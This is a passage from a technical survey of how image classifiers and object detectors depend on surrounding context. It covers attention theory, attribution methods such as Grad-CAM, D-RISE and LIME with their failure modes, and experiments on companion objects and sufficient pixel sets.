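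Karjauv tested whether cells respond to their own content by training networks on artificial images that each contained three to five geometric symbols, with a label naming one of them at random. The other symbols were therefore uncorrelated with the label. The head of a convolutional network, applied to each cell separately, gave a correct class to 94% of the cells that contained a symbol. This fits the two-cue example well, since a class score that responded to the uncorrelated symbols would have increased the loss. A small vision transformer reached only 63%, and this fell with further training, which Karjauv attributes to a training recipe too light for that kind of network.

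Natural photographs give similar but weaker evidence. Karjauv applied the heads of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, to each cell. In over 90% of the images, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the object. Blacking out everything outside the object's box changed the share of the object's cells classified correctly from 33.7% to 33.5% for the convolutional ResNet-50, and from 75.2% to 76.0% for the transformer Swin. On average, then, the surroundings do not determine how these networks classify the object's cells. They may still affect the scores, because the correct class's score can fall a long way without another class scoring higher.

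The object's class was the top prediction in at least one background cell in 34.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 89.2% for Swin. When Karjauv covered the object, Swin's figure dropped to 35.8%, so most of the evidence in its background cells had come from the object itself. Attention layers had spread this evidence to background tokens, which can carry information about the whole image.

Some of these background scores are high. An ordinary classifier has no background class, so when its head scores a patch of empty sky, one of the 1,000 object classes must score highest. Filtering out low-confidence cells only partly solves this. With one such filter on ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, the share of images with the object's class predicted in the background fell from 55.2% to 45.4%, but the share of object cells classified correctly also fell, from 58.3% to 54.1%. Detectors train on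 background examples, but their backbones often come from classifiers trained without any.

For a few classes, background cells predict the right class even without the object. With the ball covered, Swin still predicted "basketball" as the top class in at least one background cell in 96% of the basketball images, and these cells often showed players and the court. By the formula above, such content should have a large weight because it is highly informative about the label in ImageNet.

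But covering an object also introduces errors. In one photograph of a spider on its web, covering the spider changed ResNet-50's prediction for nearby patches from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and placed the same cover over the empty web, and the predictions changed in the same way. The cover had caused the change, so the figures for covered objects probably overstate the effect of real context for some classes.

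### How attention learns to select

Average pooling gives every cell the same weight. A vision transformer can do better. It cuts the image into small squares, represents each as a vector called a patch token, and mixes the tokens with weights that depend on their content. Token $i$ receives the attention weight

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ measures how well the token matches a learned query. This function, softmax, makes the tokens compete, because the weights always add up to one.

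Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, calculate how much the competition helps. In their model, an image consists of $L$ tokens of random noise, and positive images also contain a faint signal in a few tokens at unpredictable positions. Averaging dilutes the signal by a factor of order $L$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{L}$, so the signal's strength must be of order $\sqrt{L}$ for it to stand out from the noise. With the best attention weights, a strength above $\sqrt{2\ln L}$ is enough. The two expressions equal 14 and 3.2 for 196 tokens, a common number for a vision transformer, and 100 and 4.3 for 10,000 tokens. The results hold in the limit of long sequences and don't give exact thresholds for real images.

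The logarithm makes sense because the largest of $L$ random noise scores is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln L}$, and softmax can give nearly all the weight to a token whose score exceeds that. When Barnfield and colleagues replaced softmax with a function applied to each token separately, the advantage over averaging disappeared. They also show that two steps of gradient descent are enough to align the query with the signal. But if the learning rates are badly chosen, the query can point the opposite way, and attention then favours the tokens without the signal.

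*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a data model that is closer to a photograph. Every token is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. The label depends on which of two patterns, say "bird part" and "airplane part", appears in more tokens. The other patterns, such as leaves or clouds, don't affect the label. In an image labelled "bird", the bird tokens are called label-relevant. The network has one attention layer followed by a small two-layer network.

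Li and colleagues prove that training shifts attention weight onto the label-relevant tokens until they hold nearly all of it. Training enlarges the vectors the network uses to compute the scores $s_i$ for relevant patterns, and leaves the corresponding vectors for leaves and clouds almost unchanged. Softmax then turns moderate differences in score into very large differences in weight. Irrelevant tokens therefore lose influence because their share of a fixed total shrinks, even though their scores barely change. This result depends on the image containing something relevant. In a street without a sign, the weights still add up to one, so background tokens receive all the weight.

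The number of training images sufficient to guarantee perfect accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the average fraction of label-relevant tokens. When noise and errors in the initial model are small, this number grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the share of the image that the object occupies quadruples it. If the attention layer stays fixed during training, the number grows as $1/\alpha^4$, and halving the share multiplies it by sixteen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two bounds is not fully rigorous, because fewer images might also be enough, but their experiments on synthetic data followed both curves closely.

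The theorem's guarantee is weakest for small targets. The full bound takes $\alpha$, the fraction of tokens the target covers, and subtracts terms for noise and initial error before squaring. A distant sign might cover 4 of 196 tokens, or about 2%. If the subtracted terms also reach 2%, the theorem guarantees nothing.

A similar result comes from research on prompt-tuning, which adapts a trained transformer to a new task by training a few extra input vectors while the original weights stay fixed. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of photographs that each show several birds of one of two species against an irrelevant background. A relevant token indicates both that it shows a bird and which species the bird belongs to. The prompt learns to detect that a token shows a bird, which directs the network's attention to it, and a separate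 output vector learns to identify the species.

Oymak and colleagues prove that, if the "bird" signal is strong enough, a few gradient steps can with high probability reduce the total attention on the background to any chosen small amount. The required number of training images grows with the inverse fourth power of the relevant fraction, which is a steeper increase than in Li and colleagues' bound. The exponents are not directly comparable because the two bounds assume different data models, but under both, smaller objects require more training images.

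### When the background predicts the label

These proofs explain the suppression of background unrelated to the label. Barnfield and colleagues represent the background as pure noise, as do Oymak and colleagues in their results on training. Li and colleagues allow structured background patterns, such as leaves, but these don't affect the label. They also start with a model that represents different patterns as nearly perpendicular vectors, so it can tell leaves from birds from the start. All three analyse a single attention layer that sorts whole images into two classes. A detector has many layers and scores thousands of boxes, and the buses in its images are not noise and may be related to signs.

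Oymak and colleagues also show that structured background can make attention fail. In half of their images, each irrelevant token is an enlarged mirror image of a relevant one, so it indicates the wrong species. In the other half, the irrelevant tokens are blank. If 40% of the tokens are relevant and the mirrored ones are about three times as strong, an ordinary self-attention layer followed by averaging cannot do better than chance, whatever its weights. Attention that uses a prompt for "bird" still classifies every image correctly. The construction is artificial, but it shows that attention cannot always ignore the background.

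Li and colleagues tested a more realistic correlation on a deeper transformer. They inserted small pictures of birds and airplanes into larger images so that 90% of the birds but only 10% of the airplanes had plants around them. In the two-cue example, this correlation would give plants a weight of 2.20. Plants were equally common with both classes in the test images, so the ideal weight there was zero. Accuracy rose as they removed more of the background tokens, which suggests that attention had not suppressed the plants by itself, even though the background covered only about a third of each image. Part of the gain may have another cause, because removing background tokens also raised accuracy in an experiment where the background had no link to the class.

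Transformers trained on ordinary photographs also use objects that often appear alongside a class as evidence for it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces which internal features contribute to a class score. It found a feature for bird feeders contributing to "hummingbird", one for eucalyptus contributing to "koala", and one for tennis courts and players contributing to "racket". The researchers chose these classes for their known spurious correlations, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

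*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) looked for the same problem in individual images and found that secondary objects and watermarks recur among the suspicious tokens. It used annotated boxes and outlines to define the object, and had no independent labels of spurious correlations to check its scores against. The paper leaves a theory of how these correlations arise in transformers to future work. In the existing proofs, training strengthens whatever patterns predict the label. If a bus is a good predictor of a sign in the training photographs, the same process could direct attention towards the bus.

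## How the influence of the background is measured

To test whether a bus in a street photograph affects the detector's score for a sign, researchers can edit out the bus and run the detector again. But many other parts of the scene might also matter, so they usually begin with an attribution map, which estimates every region's influence on the score at once.

### Why detectors need their own maps

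Most attribution methods come from image classification, where there is only one score per class to explain. If a detector reports three signs in a photograph, each needs its own attribution map, because a bus in the scene may affect only one of them. Each prediction also includes a location, so a region can matter by moving the edge of the box even if it leaves the class score unchanged. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues) shows an umbrella whose handle led the detector to draw too large a box.

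After the image is changed, the detector returns a new list of boxes, and researchers have to decide which box, if any, corresponds to the original detection. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *PhaseWin* that a detector's output combines class, location, confidence and post-processing, which makes it harder to trace than a classifier's score.

### Maps from gradients

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods for classifiers, starts from a feature map inside the network. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ (one of the numbers in each cell's vector) at cell $(i,j)$, and let $s$ be the score to explain. With $N$ cells, the attribution of a cell is

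$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The gradient $\partial s/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the score $s$ would change if $A^k_{ij}$ increased slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all cells to give each channel a single weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted channels and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

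Because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid, it can attribute a detector's score for one object to other objects that don't affect that score. Suppose a channel responds to signs and has a value of 5 at each of two signs on a 7 by 7 grid. The score of the first sign's box depends only on the cell at that sign, so the gradient is 1 there and zero everywhere else, and the channel's weight is 1/49. Grad-CAM applies this weight to the whole channel, so both signs get the same attribution. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to one person detected by YOLOv3, the map highlighted other people too.

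Keeping each gradient at its own location solves this problem. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's value by the gradient at that cell, then adds up the results across channels. LayerCAM does almost the same but discards negative gradients first. In the example, both would give 5 to the first sign and 0 to the second. ODAM, designed for detectors, also uses the gradients at each location and can produce separate maps for the class score and the box coordinates. SSGrad-CAM++ adapts the Grad-CAM family to detectors by making its weights depend on location.

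In all these methods, a high value on the sign means that the score depends on the vector at that cell. But the backbone may already have mixed information about the bus into that vector, as Kayhan and van Gemert's results with blacked-out objects suggest, so a gradient map can attribute to the sign some influence that came from the bus.

### Maps from masked images

D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, avoids the inside of the network altogether. It hides random parts of the photograph and records what happens to the detection:

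1. The program creates a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, and keeps each cell with a probability of 0.5. It enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, with soft edges and a random shift, to make a mask. It usually makes 5,000 masks.
2. It applies each mask to the photograph and runs the detector on the result.
3. It compares every box from the masked photograph with the target box and gives each a similarity score.
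4. It takes the highest similarity as the weight of that mask.
5. It adds up all the masks, each multiplied by its weight, to get the map.

The similarity between the target $t$ and a new box $j$ is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{similarity} = \text{IoU}(t,j)\times\cos(P_t,P_j)\times O_j$$

Here $\cos(P_t,P_j)$ compares the two lists of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the objectness score, which the program leaves out for detectors that don't produce one. If the IoU is 0.8, the class similarity 0.9 and the objectness 0.7, the mask gets a weight of 0.50. A confident sign box in the wrong place gets a low weight because its IoU is low. Pixels that matter for the detection are visible mostly in masks with high weights, so they appear bright on the map.

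D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, but it is slow, taking about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor. It can also produce a map for any chosen box, including one around an object the detector missed. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had picked up some evidence of the backpack.

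Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps for each COCO class. For sinks, the average map had high values above the box, where the tap usually is. The annotators had not included the tap in the sink's box, so it counted as surrounding context.

To test whether D-RISE can reveal a known dependence, researchers added a coloured dot to an upper corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On ordinary test images, AP was 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than with normal training, while other classes were unaffected. The detector evidently relied partly on the dots. When the researchers moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector could report a second hydrant in the background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot as the cause. The average saliency map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the corner.

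This is encouraging, but the paper gives examples without counting how often the maps highlighted the dot. One example is also ambiguous, even though the dot was planted. The detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle, which the paper's text attributes to the hydrant's bottle-like top and the figure caption attributes to the dot.

LIME, an older method for classifiers, also hides parts of the image, but it first divides the image into superpixels, irregular patches of similar colour. It hides random combinations of them, records the score each time, and fits a linear model:

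$$\text{score} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the estimated contribution of that patch. A patch that covers part of a sign and part of the wall behind it gets a single coefficient, so LIME cannot separate their effects. The linear model also assumes that contributions add up, which is wrong if the detector needs the sign and the road together.

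### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

A heatmap gives every region a degree of importance, while a minimal sufficient pixel set only includes or excludes each pixel. The set is the smallest one found that still yields the detection when all other pixels are masked. The researcher must choose what counts as the same detection, for example the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score above 0.3.

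Finding the true minimum is impractical, since 50 regions have about $10^{15}$ possible subsets. A greedy search adds one region at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. The version that Gu and colleagues study ranks regions by the objective

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U\setminus X)$$

where $U$ is the set of all regions and $G(X)$ is the model's score for the target when only the regions in $X$ are visible. The first term rewards a set that is sufficient by itself. The other two measure how much the score drops when that set is removed, which rewards regions that are necessary. The first point in the ranking at which the detection reappears gives a small sufficient set, although not necessarily the smallest. Gu and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee for greedy searches doesn't apply to this objective except in trivial cases.

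Greedy search also takes many model runs, because it tests all the remaining regions again after each choice. PhaseWin, a faster version, avoids much of this repetition. On an image classifier with 50 regions per image, it cut the average number of runs from 1,736 to 872, and the selected regions restored the score only slightly more slowly.

A sufficient set can lie entirely inside the sign even when there is a lot of background leakage. If the sign scores 0.4 by itself and 0.9 in the full photograph, its pixels are sufficient at a threshold of 0.3, even though the surroundings more than double the score. Several sufficient sets may also exist, such as the left and right halves of the sign, and the search returns the first one it finds. A set that includes pixels outside the box shows that the search used context to reach the threshold, but another set may reach it without context.

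### Scoring a map

To summarise a map in one number, researchers often use the attribution share, the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the target:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{positive attribution on the target}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole image}}$$

Interpreting a share requires knowing the target's size. A uniform map, which carries no information, gives a share of 0.60 to an object that covers 60% of the image, but only 0.017 to the speed-limit sign, which covers 100 by 100 pixels of a 1,000 by 600 photograph. A share of 0.50 is therefore 30 times what a uniform map gives the sign, but less than it gives the larger object.

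How a study treats faint attribution can matter just as much. Some studies count all pixels above a threshold equally. Suppose every pixel of the sign has a value of 1.0 and every other pixel has 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the sign's share is 100%. Without a threshold it is 14%, because faint attribution over a large area adds up. If that faint attribution reflects real leakage, the threshold hides it.

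But faint attribution can also be an artefact. Suppose a D-RISE mask gets an average weight of 0.8 when it shows the sign and 0.2 when it hides the sign, and nothing else affects the detection. Masks that show an irrelevant pixel show the sign half the time, so their average weight is 0.5. The sign's share of the raw sum of masks would then be only 2.6%, but subtracting the 0.5 baseline would raise it to 100%. Shares from different methods are therefore comparable only if the maps have the same baseline and threshold.

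The pointing test, or "pointing game", checks only whether the highest point of the map falls on the target. For YOLOv3 detections on COCO, Petsiuk and colleagues report that the highest point fell within the target's box for 97% of D-RISE maps and 52% of Grad-CAM maps, and within its exact outline for 85% and 42%. Grad-CAM was a weak competitor here because they did not adapt it to detectors.

The pointing test and the attribution share both count attribution on the target as correct. This makes them poor tests of a map if the detector really uses the background, as Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge. A low share may mean that the detector relies on the background or that the map is wrong, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

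Insertion and deletion tests avoid this assumption. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in order of attribution, starting with the highest, and repeatedly reruns the detector. If the map is accurate, the detection disappears quickly and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test adds the same pixels to an empty image in the same order, so an accurate map gives a large area. A map that highlights the bus can do well on both tests if the bus affects the sign's score.

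D-RISE had the best insertion score, 0.56 compared with 0.46 for a plain gradient map. Their deletion scores were almost equal, 0.044 for D-RISE and 0.046 for the gradient map, even though the gradient map did not distinguish one detected object from another. Removing pixels soon destroys a detection even if they are removed in an imperfect order, so the deletion test may not distinguish good maps from mediocre ones. Both tests also use heavily damaged images unlike anything in training, and they favour methods such as greedy search, which choose regions by nearly the same criterion that the tests measure.

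### Different maps of the same seal detector

Results for a detector of harbour seals on floating ice show how much the measured influence of the background depends on the method. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) trained Faster R-CNN on drone photographs from Glacier Bay in Alaska and compared three kinds of attribution map on 76 test images. *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) later reported figures for ordinary LIME on what appears to be the same detector. The shares below count pixels with medium or high attribution.

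| Method | Attribution share inside the boxes | Highest point inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 94.7% |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| LIME, adapted to detectors | 48.8% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary LIME | 16.2% | 17.9% |

*On Thin Ice* labels the method behind its 48.8% "LIME", but this version suppresses attribution far from the boxes, and the figures are identical to those later published for Det-LIME. The comparison with ordinary LIME is somewhat unfair, because ordinary LIME explains only the most confident detection in each image. When *Det-LIME* compared the methods on the same seals, ordinary LIME had a share of 22.1% and Det-LIME had 52.3%.

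Ordinary LIME did poorly partly because its superpixels often covered both a seal and the adjacent ice. Det-LIME uses finer segments and matches each detection to its counterpart in the masked image by IoU. It then multiplies each superpixel's coefficient by the fraction of the superpixel inside the box and by a factor that shrinks with distance from the box's centre.

Part of the high share results from these multiplications. A superpixel entirely outside the box gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the detector depends on it. Det-LIME can therefore reveal reliance on ice at the edge of a seal but not on ice further away. The multiplications also pull the point of highest attribution towards the centre of the box. In a second experiment, on penguins, Det-LIME's share (39.8%) was no better than that of a more stable variant of LIME (40.2%) when both explained the same birds. The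 paper leaves insertion and deletion tests to future work.

The detector and the photographs did not change, so the range from 16% to 68% must come from the methods. None of these figures can be taken as the share of its evidence that the detector draws from the seal.

*On Thin Ice* also edited the photographs. Its program covered superpixels in or just around a seal's box, one at a time, until the detector's confidence fell below 0.5 or the program reached its limit. Plain fill removed 97% of the detections, random noise 80% and blur 21%. This is good evidence that the detector needs the seal's own pixels. The paper also infers that the detector relies on body contours rather than contextual shortcuts, but the edits left the wider scene unchanged, so a detector that required both a seal and the surrounding ice would have produced the same result.

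### Attribution where the network is blind

The most direct test of a map is to build a network that cannot use part of the image and check whether the map highlights that part. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did this with an image classifier in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature map to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The correct class was still among the classifier's top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

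They then made two sets of 100 images, with each image showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the unusable strip. To score a map, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole image, so the score is not the strip's share of the attribution. On a scale of 0 to 100, Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on one set and 21.6 on the other. The correct score was zero, and a uniform map would score about 49. Grad-CAM thus did better than a uniform map but still highlighted animals that could not have influenced the prediction.

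The cause is the same averaging that confuses two signs in a detector. The upper animal gives a channel a positive weight, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the lower animal as well. An attribution share from Grad-CAM can therefore indicate background leakage where none is possible. HiResCAM, which uses the gradient at each cell, scored exactly zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test LayerCAM, but its formula also multiplies by the gradient at each cell, which is zero in the disconnected part, so it should score zero too.

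### Salience and usefulness

A map may also highlight something because it stands out visually. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained classifiers on three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the label.
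- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the label.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The confounded classifiers learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph, fell from 92% on confounded test data to 79% on balanced test data. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter on the confounded classifiers' maps than on the balanced classifiers' maps.

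Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when a test image had the watermark and around 1 when it did not, regardless of how they had trained the classifier. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the attribution method, while whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced similar maps.

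Another experiment reversed the numerical coding of brightness so that dark pixels had high values. The images contained the same information, and the retrained classifiers were about as accurate as before. Yet two of the five methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. This is strong evidence that these two methods' maps depend on raw pixel values, which are unrelated to the watermark's relevance to the task.

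The results are less damaging to the measurement of influence than to the search for spurious correlations, because a cue can affect a score without being useful. Classifiers trained without watermarks dropped from an AUROC of 90% to 87% when half the test images had one. The watermark therefore influenced them, and a map that highlights it is accurate in that respect. Even the balanced classifiers may have used the watermark's pixels to correct for its effect on the animal underneath. But someone looking for a learned shortcut would have suspected all three kinds of classifier, although only one kind had learned it.

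Clark and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their five methods did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or D-RISE. D-RISE should be less easily misled by a conspicuous object that has no effect on the detection, because such an object doesn't change the weights of the masks. But the planted dot in the D-RISE experiment was both conspicuous and useful to the detector, so a good control would be to show the same dot to a detector trained on images without it.

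### Confirming a map by editing the image

By itself, a heatmap can suggest which regions to investigate. If the map for the speed-limit sign highlights the bus, the next step is to edit out the bus and check whether the sign's score changes. The planted-dot experiment is convincing because it didn't rely on heatmaps. Moving the dot produced false hydrant detections, which showed that the detector depended on the dot.

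The edit needs controls. Suppose the sign's score drops from 0.90 to 0.25 when a grey patch covers the bus. If the same patch over an equal area of road also lowers the score to about 0.25, the patch is probably the cause, as Karjauv's cover was in the spider-web photograph. Replacing the bus with a realistic stretch of street in one copy and a parked van in another would help separate the effect of the bus from the effect of damage to the image. Repeating the edits over many photographs would show whether the dependence is general or specific to one scene.

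A detector can be influenced by buses even when the map leaves the bus dark. If the street contains two buses and either is enough to raise the sign's score, hiding one at a time doesn't change the score, so a method that does this gives both an attribution of zero. D-RISE hides both in about a quarter of its masks, so it would give each some attribution, but only about half as much as it would give a single bus with the same effect. Measuring the full influence of the buses requires an edit that removes both.

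## How detectors come to depend on the scene around an object

A sign detector can use a nearby bus as evidence of a sign because the receptive fields of its features are large enough to include both. The size of these fields depends on the network's layers.

### How surrounding pixels reach an object's features

A convolutional layer computes each cell of its feature map from a small window of cells in the previous layer, usually 3 by 3. Each of those cells already combines information from a window of its own, so the receptive field grows with every layer. If the field is $r$ pixels wide, another layer with a window $k$ cells wide enlarges it to

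$$r' = r + (k-1)\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring cells of the previous layer. Steps that shrink the map, such as pooling, usually double $d$, so the later layers widen the field fastest. For the last feature map of ResNet-50, a common backbone, the formula gives more than 400 pixels. A cell centred on a 100-pixel speed-limit sign can therefore receive information from a bus 100 pixels to the side of it.

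A network with a large receptive field can use an object's surroundings, but it doesn't necessarily do so. To find out when networks do, Kayhan and van Gemert built artificial images in which they controlled how well the surroundings predicted the target. Each image had four quadrants filled with small pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing, shoes and bags. The network had to tell whether the target, in the top left quadrant, was a pullover or a shirt. The other three quadrants held other items.

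They trained three small networks that differed only in whether and where they cropped around the target. One cropped the input image, as R-CNN does, another cropped the feature map, as Faster R-CNN does, and the third used the whole image, as YOLO does. In some versions of the data, each kind of target appeared with its own set of other items. Pullovers appeared with a dress, a coat and a bag, and shirts with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

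| Content of the other three quadrants | Cropped input | Cropped feature map | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random items | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Usual companions 75% of the time | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Usual companions always | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Usual companions in training, swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

When the companions always matched the target in training, the network that used the whole image learned to rely on them completely. After the swap, it got every image wrong, even though the pullovers and shirts looked the same. This is an extreme case of the two-cue example. As a cue's agreement with the label approaches 100%, its ideal weight grows without limit and outweighs any evidence from the target itself.

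Cropping the feature map barely helped. If the pooling windows were the usual 2 by 2, each cell in this small network had a receptive field of at most 10 by 10 pixels, so the crop contained information from only a narrow strip of the neighbouring quadrants. That strip was evidently enough to identify the companions. Receptive fields in a real detector are far larger, so a crop can contain information from much more of the scene.

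Random items also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points for the network that used the whole image, although they carried no information about the target. With only 2,000 training images, the network probably kept small weights on some of these items by chance. Content irrelevant to the label can therefore reduce accuracy more than an empty background does.

No photographic dataset has objects that appear together as reliably as these, so Kayhan and van Gemert also tested detectors on COCO. They began with the object on a black background and gradually uncovered the photograph around it. Accuracy peaked at 90.2% for Faster R-CNN and 87% for YOLOv3 when 100 pixels were visible on each side, then fell as more of the scene appeared. For three quarters of the classes, accuracy was higher with part of the surroundings visible than with all of them. In Jamali and colleagues' terms, the benefit came mainly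 from local context (the pixels and objects near the target) and less from global context (the scene as a whole). But the remaining black border may also have helped by hiding other objects that could confuse the detector.

YOLOv3 classified objects 4.7% more accurately when their own boxes were blacked out than when everything else was. For a small object, however, blacking out the surroundings destroys almost the entire photograph, while blacking out the box leaves the photograph nearly intact and reveals the object's size and proportions. The result therefore doesn't show that surroundings generally contain more evidence than the object. The effects also varied widely by class. Without the surroundings, YOLOv3 lost more than 65% of its accuracy on baseball gloves, handbags and books, but became more accurate on cats, beds and giraffes. Both detectors lost more than 70% of their accuracy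 on dogs and fire hydrants when the objects' own pixels were missing.

### Companion objects inside trained detectors

Two other early studies, from 2021 and 2023, looked for learned associations between objects in detectors trained on ordinary photographs. Cao and Johnson inverted detectors for a single object by changing an image's pixels to raise the score of one anchor, ignoring all the others. Other objects still appeared in the images, including broccoli near a carrot, a bed and a couch below a dog and a cat, and a potted plant near a couch. Because the procedure changes pixels mainly to raise the score, content outside the anchor must have contributed to that score.

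Cao and Johnson counted these companion objects by generating 1,000 images for each class and running the same detector on them. People appeared near more than 20% of the beds, but beds rarely appeared in the images generated for people. The positions also made sense, with surfboards and boats below people and umbrellas above them. Since the same detector generated the images and identified the companion objects, some of these objects may be patterns that only this detector would recognise.

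The surroundings also varied with the object's size. Small cars appeared with roads or houses and small dogs with people, while large objects appeared as loose collections of parts and textures with little coherent scenery. This fits the results of Borji and Iranmanesh, whose detector lost most of its accuracy on small objects placed on a white canvas but none on large ones. A car 30 pixels wide has few details, so the road beneath it adds proportionally more evidence.

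Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, examined real photographs instead of artificial images. They treated each channel of a layer as a "concept", a visual pattern to which the channel responds. Their method starts with the score of one detected object and works backwards through the network. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

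$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share that belongs to neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to that neuron, and $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions from all inputs. Following only the share that passes through one channel gives an attribution map for the concept that channel represents.

In one example, a segmentation network, which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes as a detector does, found a horse jumping a hurdle. One of the concepts that contributed to the "horse" prediction responds to vertical bars, and its map highlights the hurdle. This concept map indicates which pattern the network responded to around the hurdle, while an ordinary attribution map would show only that the area mattered.

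To find such cases automatically, Dreyer and colleagues computed a context score for each concept, defined as the average fraction of its positive attribution that falls outside the object. They checked these scores by covering the background with noise, grey or random colours and measuring how much each concept's contribution changed. The correlation between the scores and these changes was 0.69, but only 0.25 when they used Grad-CAM to compute the scores.

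The detector YOLOv6 used concepts that respond to dogs as evidence for frisbees. In one photograph, painting out the dog made the detector miss the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts inside the network had a much smaller effect over a larger set of examples, lowering the frisbee's output by about 6% before its conversion to a score. If that output were 2, the score would drop only from 0.88 to 0.87. The tests differ because painting out the dog removes every trace of it and may also damage the picture. Switching off the same concepts made no significant difference in photographs without a dog, which is good evidence that the small effect came from the dog.

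Surfboards and people showed an asymmetry similar to that between beds and people. Switching off "person" concepts lowered the scores of surfboards more than switching off "surfboard" concepts lowered the scores of people. In the training photographs, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. The absence of a person is therefore much stronger evidence against a surfboard than the absence of a surfboard is against a person.

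### Sufficient pixels outside the box

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) measured how often detectors use pixels outside an object, which the examples in these studies don't show. In *Out-of-the-box*, they searched COCO photographs with exactly one detection for minimal sets of pixels that were sufficient to produce that detection. These sets lay at least partly outside the predicted box in 62.4% of cases for YOLOv11, 63.3% for the transformer detector RT-DETR and 74.6% for Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN figure is the least certain, because the paper gives two different sample sizes for that model and a breakdown of the cases that adds up to about 106%.

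These percentages are high partly because one pixel outside the box is enough for a case to count. On average, 94% of the sufficient pixels lay inside the box for YOLO detections with confidence above 0.91, compared with 53% for detections with confidence below 0.29. Outside pixels therefore matter most when confidence is low, as expected if context compensates for weak evidence from the object. But even among YOLO detections with confidence above 0.85, 55% of the sets of sufficient pixels included at least one pixel outside the box.

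Some sets contained no pixels from inside the box, so the surroundings alone were enough to produce the detection. This happened in 0.9% of cases for YOLO and 6.7% for RT-DETR, and most of these RT-DETR detections had very high confidence.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also cite the low overlap between the box and the sufficient set as evidence of reliance on context. They measure overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient averaged 0.28 for YOLO's most confident detections. This is weak evidence, because the coefficient is also low for a small set that lies entirely inside the box. A set that covers 15% of the box and nothing outside it has a coefficient of 0.26.

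The study also measured how often a detection disappeared after a single small change, such as a blur, to only the sufficient pixels inside the box or only those outside it. For YOLO, this happened in 7.8% of cases when the change was inside the box and 3.3% when it was outside. For RT-DETR, the figures were 0.10% and 0.07%. Counts in the paper's supplement imply higher rates if every change was tried on every detection, but about the same ratio of inside to outside.

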